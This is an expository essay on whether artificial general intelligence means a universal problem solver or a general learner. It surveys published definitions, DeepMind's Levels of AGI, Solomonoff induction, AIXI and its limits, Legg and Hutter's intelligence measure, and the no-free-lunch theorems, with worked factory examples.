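# Is AGI a universal problem solver or a general learner?

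## What researchers mean by general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform, or learn to perform, many kinds of task. A narrow system, by contrast, performs one kind of task and cannot transfer its ability to others. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Some writers picture a machine that can already solve any problem it is given, while others picture a very capable learner that starts out ignorant of most things but can learn them. Which picture people have in mind affects their views on whether AGI is possible, when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

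The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess better than almost anyone but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024) that such projects frustrated some AI researchers, who thought the field had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. They used the term "AGI" to try to revive that original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told the magazine that the label was pejorative because it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

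The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appears in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which lists "advanced artificial general intelligence" among the technologies that might set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. The AI researchers who spread the term came up with it separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too controversial, so he e-mailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he thought "strong AI" was worse because it implied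 that Deep Blue was weak and philosophers already used it for a thesis about machines having minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

### Three pictures

One of Gubrud's examples of work for such a system was running a factory, which helps distinguish the kinds of system people imagine. Suppose an AI system has to run a ceramic filter plant whose machines, staff and suppliers are all new to it.

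A universal solver is an idealised machine that would do well at every problem, or at every computable one (one that some step-by-step procedure can solve), without adapting to any of them. It would run the filter plant well from the first shift, and would do equally well in a shipyard or in a plant whose machines followed a rule no engineer would choose.

An omniscient reasoner is an idealised machine that draws every valid conclusion at once and needs little or no observation. Given a plant's floor plan and a single invoice, it would work out, without inspecting the plant, which kiln runs hot, which supplier is about to be late and what the best schedule is for the next month.

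A general learner is a system that can gain skill in many domains, including ones where it starts with none. If it were put to work running a filter plant, it would do badly at first. It would read the manuals, watch a few shifts, ask the operators why they do things a certain way, try a different firing temperature and probably ruin a batch. After some weeks it would run the plant well, and if its owners then moved it to a hospital laundry, it could start learning again there. This definition doesn't specify how fast the system learns or how good it eventually gets, and there may be jobs it never masters.

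The idea of a universal solver concerns the range of problems a system can solve, while the idea of an omniscient reasoner concerns what it can infer from evidence, so a person could believe in either without the other. A system could also be a general learner without being either, although writers on both sides of arguments about AGI sometimes switch between these ideas within a paragraph.

### Doing, learning and scope

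Most published definitions describe something less powerful than the two idealised machines. They differ mainly in whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and in which tasks count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses these two differences as the axes of a chart. One of its co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of the idea of AGI. The vertical axis runs from already being able to do tasks to being able to learn them. The horizontal axis is scope, the set of tasks over which someone claims a system is general. The paper distinguishes four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

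A definition's position on the vertical axis can determine which systems count as AGI. One hypothetical system performs a thousand occupations at expert level from the day it is switched on but cannot learn another. It relies entirely on trained-in skill, meaning skill it already has when someone puts it to use. A second system can do none of these occupations at first but can learn any of them in a month. If AGI means doing, the first system qualifies and the second does not, at least until someone has taught it. Only the second qualifies if AGI means learning.

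Five definitions show how far apart the answers lie.

| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Do, though doing well involves learning | Every computable environment |
| Chollet (2019) | Learn, and learn efficiently | A broad range of tasks, with human intelligence as the yardstick |
| OpenAI charter (2018) | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Do, with learning new skills among the required abilities | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
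| Yudkowsky | Learn | Far wider than a chimpanzee's, with no fixed list |

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formal version covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this puts ability above adaptability. Their objection seems half right. The score measures success, but nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can succeed only by learning as it goes.

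François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, comes close to equating intelligence with learning ability. He defines it as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. By this definition, high performance that required enormous amounts of practice is only weak evidence of intelligence. He grants that even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

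OpenAI's charter has the most practical definition of the five. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with no mention of learning. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a similar working definition in its overview *AGI*. It describes AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects lasting months. Completing a project that long requires learning a good deal along the way, so a definition based on tasks starts to include learning once the tasks are long enough. For example, running an unfamiliar factory for a year is a single task, and the thousand-job system might well fail it.

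Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defines general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn a vastly greater variety of things than chimpanzees do, even though the two species share most of their DNA and human brains are only about three times as large. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but humans developed special relativity and built skyscrapers without an instinct for either. On his account, an AGI would also be able to learn domains it knew nothing about at the start. Because this definition is comparative, it is hard to refute by pointing to something humans cannot do. But it is vague about how much wider than a chimpanzee's a system's range has to be, and it provides no test.

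Researchers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a real AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. By this account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Under the older definition, the filter plant is a fair test only if the system must also unjam the conveyor.

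### The levels of AGI

The most detailed attempt to apply these distinctions is *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. It proposes judging a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism inside, and measuring generality and performance separately. The tasks should be cognitive, with robotics optional, and should include "metacognitive" abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. A demonstrated ability is enough, even if no one has deployed the system. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. Finally, the paper proposes defining stages of progress toward AGI rather than a single endpoint.

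The result is a grid of performance against generality. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
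| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Above the emerging level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who can write English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier authors, including Legg, had in mind, while OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI". On this grid, much of the apparent disagreement about whether AGI exists is about which performance level counts as AGI.

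The framework's weak part is its measure of generality, which has only two columns, narrow and general. As Scientific American pointed out, the framework does not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this treatment of generality as either present or absent. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks that an agent masters. That seems a clear improvement, since breadth comes in degrees, though someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Google DeepMind has since tried to specify what to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that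 an AGI should match, on the grounds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

Better tests probably can't settle a disagreement between definitions that measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, a definition based on psychologists' batteries of mental tests, and Chollet's skill-acquisition approach. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

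### Level of ability, human likeness and consciousness

Generality and level of ability can vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) could turn to almost any subject but were barely articulate. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, takes both examples from a conversation with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who concludes from them that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that generality is the key property and that language models had it. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, and the resulting models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

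Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but deny that it is sufficient. In their view, a model that can attempt mathematics or programming but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough performance. The dispute seems to be more about the threshold than the facts, since they classify the same models as "Emerging AGI". It matters mostly because people expect such different things from AGI. Someone who hears in 2026 that OpenAI's latest model may be AGI could reasonably expect a system that can discuss anything, or one that outperforms everyone at everything.

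A third possibility is a system that matches people. "Human-level" is often used as a synonym for "general" because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence. But evolution also gave humans specialized abilities for walking, throwing and outwitting one another, and there's no obvious reason why a machine with a wide capacity to learn should have the same strengths. A general learner could be weaker overall than any adult human and still learn new domains that no chess program could. It could also far surpass humans. Goertzel, quoted by Musser, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks where humans can be beaten, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

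Others, he adds, are asking whether the machine is conscious. The literature on definitions mostly treats that as a separate question. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems need not be "conscious" so long as they could do the work. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out because it concerns inner processes and there is no agreed way to measure it. Goldfeder and colleagues consider adding subjective experience to their chart as a third axis, but decide against it for much the same reason.

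### Who believes in the universal solver

The people who popularised the term AGI did not think it meant a machine that could do everything. Goertzel lists "general" among the name's weak points because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". He says every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, though one system can still be more general than another.

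The idea of AGI as a universal problem solver appears much more often in the writing of critics. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. These are good reasons to doubt that one mind could be best at everything, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a system could learn many things moderately well, much as a child does.

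Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that no definition of AGI can be both feasible and consistent. They reject any definition that covers every computable task as infeasible, because resources are finite, and any narrower definition as inconsistent, because a system confined to a subset of tasks is not truly general. But this argument depends on reading "general" as "universal", which ordinary usage doesn't support. A general hospital, for example, does not treat every possible disease of every possible organism. They propose a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and also learn useful tasks outside the human range, which is an ambitious general learner under another name.

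Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint in December 2025, when he wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with him. But according to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis also holds that human brains could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On the chart, that is learning with unlimited scope, so the two camps disagree less than the exchange suggests. They differ on whether we can learn anything about real brains from an ability that needs unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues think we can't.

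Popular accounts make AGI sound universal mostly because they are loosely worded. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes a system that would match human cognitive abilities across any task. Taken literally, "any task" is universal, but the comparison with humans limits it to things people can do, which is presumably all the writer meant.

That leaves a small group who mean "universal" literally. Legg and Hutter chose the word because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the standard. They offered their definition as a mathematical ideal and said explicitly that practical obstacles stood between it and a usable test.

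## The universal solver as a mathematical ideal

Some early AI researchers tried to build a universal solver directly. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that kept its problem-solving method separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. A user gave it a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators, the moves that turn one state into another.

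GPS chose its moves by means–ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator couldn't be applied in the current state, GPS set the subgoal of reaching a state where it could. Suppose the goal is to get a crate of filters from a factory to a hospital. The difference is location, and driving a truck reduces it. The truck has a flat tyre, so the first subgoal is to get it working. Changing the tyre requires a jack, so the next subgoal is to find one. When GPS reached a subgoal it could achieve at once, it did so and then returned to the earlier subgoals in reverse order.

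GPS proved theorems in elementary logic and solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It didn't get much further. People had to write the operators and the table of differences for each new kind of problem, so much of the understanding came from them. Means–ends analysis works best when a solver can remove differences one at a time. In most real problems, removing one difference creates another, so the program has to search through combinations of moves.

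The number of combinations grows very fast. Twenty jobs can go through a single kiln in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. With 25 jobs it would need about 490 million years. Practical scheduling programs avoid trying every order by using knowledge of the particular problem's structure, but a general solver was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

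Newell and Simon later included such limits in their definition of intelligence. In 1976 they required only behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings "within some limits of speed and complexity". Legg and Hutter (2007) quote this definition in *Universal Intelligence* and reject it. Other theorists ignored the limits and asked what a perfect solver would do with unlimited computing. The question isn't trivial even then, because some problems haven't been fully specified. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing would give perfect chess at once but wouldn't produce a machine that can drive a car, because nobody has written down exactly what the driving problem is.

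### Prediction with every possible program

The theory starts with prediction. A person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. But Legg and Hutter give a polynomial, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the data, and people choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff gave "simpler" an exact meaning. His method starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability that a symbol comes next is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that print it next.

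Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 15. The shorter one has 32 times the weight, so the method gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of about 97%. If the next symbol contradicts that prediction, the method permanently discards the shorter program and uses the longer one.

Hutter shows that if any program generates the sequence, this method's total error is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. The error on each symbol is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the method gave to the correct symbol. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35, so even over an endless sequence the method can give the correct symbol a probability of 50% or less at most 138 times. It achieves this without being told which program generates the sequence. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction is a solved problem,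 leaving aside the computation it requires.

### AIXI

A predictor only watches, whereas most problems also require action. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent called AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. At each turn it chooses

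next action = argmaxₐ maxₚ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- V(p, q) is the total reward the agent would collect from now until the horizon if it followed policy p (a complete rule for choosing actions) and the world were program q.
- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for that program, so simple worlds count for more.
- Σ adds up the results over every program q that agrees with everything the agent has done and seen so far.
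- maxₚ finds the best policy among those that begin with action a.
- argmaxₐ picks the action for which that best policy has the highest total.

In a simple example, the agent runs a kiln with two settings, hot and cool. Only two programs fit what it has seen: a 10-bit program in which hot firing makes good filters and cool firing ruins them, and a 12-bit program in which the reverse is true. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Ten firings remain, and each good batch earns a reward of 1. If the agent starts hot, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 good batches, since it would switch to cool after a ruined first batch. If it starts cool, it can expect 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2. It therefore starts hot, and if the first batch is ruined, it discards the 10-bit program and fires cool from then on.

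AIXI, the best-known mathematical version of a universal solver, is a learner. It has unlimited computing power and considers every computable world, but it doesn't know at the start which world it is in. It has to find out by acting, and it makes mistakes along the way. Hutter contrasts it with an agent that can act optimally from the first move only because it has been told the true environment.

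More computing power would not remove this ignorance. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to none. An environment with the two actions swapped is just as computable. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has any evidence about which one it is in. Therefore, no machine could run every possible factory well from its first shift, even with infinite computing power.

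Good reasoning can also lead to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No." After a few rounds, an intelligent player says "Yes" every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says it in round 13. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might survive. Similarly, Hutter notes that a robot can run out of battery before it learns that batteries need charging. He concludes that a robot in the real world can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood.

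### Measuring universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a score that any agent could in principle receive. It is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them equally. They used Occam's razor again and gave simple environments more weight.

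They checked the score against some simple agents. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. One that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations does better, because many environments contain some pattern of that kind. If it also remembers its previous move, it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. Looking two steps ahead helps it on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately but climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Each addition generally raises the score, and AIXI has the highest score possible.

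Deep Blue scores below the simple table-keeper, because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns in other environments. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless without help from its programmers. They aren't sure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

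In an example with three environments, a specialist scores 1 in environment A and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.094 |

The specialist scores higher because A carries almost 80% of the total weight and C less than 1%. This seems odd for a measure of general intelligence, but breadth raises the score mainly when it covers simple environments.

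If A instead has a complexity of 5 bits and B 3 bits, the specialist's score falls to 0.031 and the generalist's stays at 0.094, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Such a swap is possible because an environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and that length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the program. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language. Chess is a simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it, but it takes many lines in most languages, which have no such command.

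Changing machines alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Theorists often regard this dependence as harmless for that reason, and in prediction it adds only a limited number of errors over an endless sequence. But in the example above, shifts of at most two bits changed the winner. A shift of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

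Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested using only simple machines and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Hutter had written in 2003 that he expected AIXI to turn out to be universally optimal, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike published results that they described as "entirely negative".

Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its score is calculated with another. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with some choice of machine. Another claim made for AIXI is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because for any policy one can construct an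 environment that rewards it and penalizes the others.

The choice of machine affects how AIXI behaves as well as how it scores, because it determines AIXI's prior, meaning what it assumes before it sees any data. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary routine. Suppose an AIXI controller in a factory gives 100 times more weight to the hypothesis "the world is normal, but if I ever depart from the old foreman's routine I will get zero reward forever" than to "the world is normal". As long as the controller keeps to the routine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so it never gets evidence for one over the other. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, it expects less than 0.01 from departing. It will therefore keep to the routine as long as it expects the routine to yield more than that, however much better the alternatives are.

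This can make AIXI perform worse than chance. If the routine correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence, AIXI copies it and gets a third of the bits right, while coin flips would get half. Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime assigns every action the same value.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to find one by measuring how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. We could instead require a machine to have a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but we would still have to choose the trusted machine. Any sensible choice of machine would probably rank a flexible learner above Deep Blue. It is much less clear that all sensible choices would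 give the same ranking for two strong but very different systems, such as one that already performs a thousand jobs and one that could learn any of them in a month.

The bad priors cause lasting damage because AIXI explores too little. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but may never find out what other actions would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment, but bad priors provide counterexamples. More exploration helps, as in Thompson sampling, where an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as though it were true.

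But exploration also has drawbacks. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best still achievable from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. To meet this standard, it has to take actions that it already considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no action can improve its performance, since doing nothing is then optimal. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for general agents would be.

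### Why no computer can run AIXI

Even with a well-chosen reference machine, nobody can build AIXI, because of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and looping forever if it is "stops". The first program would therefore be wrong about the second.

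The same obstacle prevents anyone from computing Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A researcher who has one program that prints the string could run all the shorter programs side by side. Some would stop with the wrong output, and others would still be running a year later and might or might not eventually print the string. The researcher's estimate can fall as more programs finish, but there is no general way to know when it has reached the true value. AIXI's calculation has the same problem because it requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history.

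The halting problem also limits the tasks any solver could perform. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that if "any problem" is taken literally, it includes deciding whether any given program halts, so no algorithm can solve every problem. If the definition covers only a class of problems that some system can solve, he argues, "universal problem solver" just means competence in a chosen domain. His first point rules out a literal reading. The second seems too strong, because domains differ enormously in size, and a system competent in most of what humans do would deserve a different name from one that only plays chess.

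Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to length l and allows each one t steps of computing per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect. AIXItl first searches through all mathematical proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate this reward. At every turn it then runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that can be proven, within the chosen proof length, never to overestimate.

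The computing time per turn is on the order of 2^l × t. With programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of a 13-character password, and a microsecond for each, a single turn would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The initial search through proofs would typically take even longer. Hutter says a direct implementation could handle toy environments at best. The reliance on proofs is another weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, constructs a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

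Working approximations of AIXI give up much of its universality. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues described one in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It replaces the set of all programs with much simpler prediction models that look back a fixed number of steps, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining every one. Without being given the rules, the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. This is general learning, though over a very small scope.

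Researchers have approximated the score. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test asks people or machines to continue letter sequences, and it grades difficulty with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. Legg and Hutter object that test takers only have to spot patterns and never have to act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) addressed that gap with a prototype test in which agents interact with environments, and used it to compare several learning algorithms. Any such test can only sample from the infinite set of environments.

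### AIXI as a theoretical standard

Hutter says that AIXI reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions" and could serve as a general model from which researchers derive practical ones. Its defenders don't claim that it is a design for a working machine. AIXI also separates efficient use of information from efficient use of computation, which are easy to confuse. It would need very little information to learn to break a well-known type of encryption, but an enormous amount of computation. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard if people treat it as relative to a choice of universal Turing machine.

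Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they defined it as a sequence that passes certain tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passes them all. On their view, the right response to an untestable definition is to find better tests. Legg and Hutter also defend leaving computing resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person.

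Goldfeder and colleagues are correct that finite resources put such a standard out of reach, but their objection matters only if a standard has to be reachable. Engineers compare real engines with an ideal engine that nobody can build, and the comparison is useful because they can calculate the ideal engine's efficiency. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or say how far short of it a given system falls, so the theory has probably been more useful for clarifying ideas than for measuring progress.

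Another objection is that Hutter's model treats the agent and its environment as separate machines that exchange symbols, with neither able to reach the other's working memory. A real factory controller runs on a computer inside the factory, where a power cut or a leaking roof can change its computations. AIXI also considers only computable worlds, and it isn't computable, so it could never exactly represent a world that contains another AIXI.

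*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Legg and Hutter defend the razor mainly by saying that people generally consider it rational and that intelligence tests reward it. This shows that the preference for simplicity is common, but not that it suits the world. A better argument is that no one can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so any weighting must eventually neglect almost all of them. This makes some preference unavoidable but doesn't determine which one.

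Legg and Hutter rely on the same preference to answer critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, and they reply that it doesn't apply because their measure weights environments unequally. The reply is mathematically correct, but its relevance to real learners depends on whether the problems they face are simple in the way the weighting assumes.

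## Whether mathematical limits rule out general intelligence

Critics of AGI often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first ones, about learning, in the 1990s, and he and William Macready added a version for search in 1997. According to Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), all algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. The introductory site AISafety.info explains the name by saying that an algorithm that beats chance on some problems has to "pay for lunch" by doing worse on others. Some people have concluded from the theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about AGI are therefore overblown.

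### A proof with three kilns

Suppose a filter plant has three kilns, A, B and C, and each makes either good filters (1) or bad ones (0). There are eight possible combinations, each of which is a function from the three kilns to {0, 1}. A learner sees the results from A and B and has to predict the result from C. The table compares two learners, one that always predicts C will match B and one that always predicts it won't.

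| Kiln A | Kiln B | Kiln C | Predicts "same as B" | Predicts "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases, and so is every other learner. Once a learner has seen A and B, exactly two of the eight functions fit, and they differ only at C. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it makes the same prediction and is right in one of them. This holds for each of the four possible results from A and B. A learner that tosses a coin is also right half the time on average.

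More data doesn't help. If the learner has seen 19 of 20 kilns, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the last kiln. The general theorem is that if every possible way of labelling the examples has equal weight, any learner that sorts examples into two classes has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on those it hasn't seen.

The tie extends beyond the average to the whole distribution of mistakes. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. They show that every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one.

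The search version concerns algorithms that try one option after another to find the best, such as the firing temperature that wastes the least fuel. Wolpert compares an algorithm that moves toward lower values with one that moves toward higher values. Even when the aim is to find low values, the first algorithm's total advantage over the second on some functions equals its total disadvantage on the others.

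Wolpert's oddest example concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A scientist holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the part held back. A second scientist does the same but keeps the worst one. The second scientist's predictions about new data are just as good as the first's when averaged over all possible functions. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct functions on which the second scientist does better, and hard to imagine anyone preferring that method.

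### What equal weighting assumes

In the kiln example, the results from A and B contain no information about C. With equal weights, this stays true however much the learner has seen, so even after a thousand good batches in a row, the next is as likely to be bad as good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 critique in which Rao and colleagues call the equal-weight assumption the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so it's unsurprising that all learners tie under that assumption.

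According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when every function in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling its values among the inputs. Suppose filters fired at five rising temperatures have strengths of 2, 5, 9, 6 and 3. A closed set containing this function would also contain 9, 2, 6, 3, 5 and every other ordering. In real kilns, strength usually rises to a peak and then falls, so an engineer who gets better filters at 1,200 degrees than at 1,100 has good reason to try 1,250 next. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible share of all possible sets are closed under permutation, and that the kinds of problems people face in practice probably aren't.

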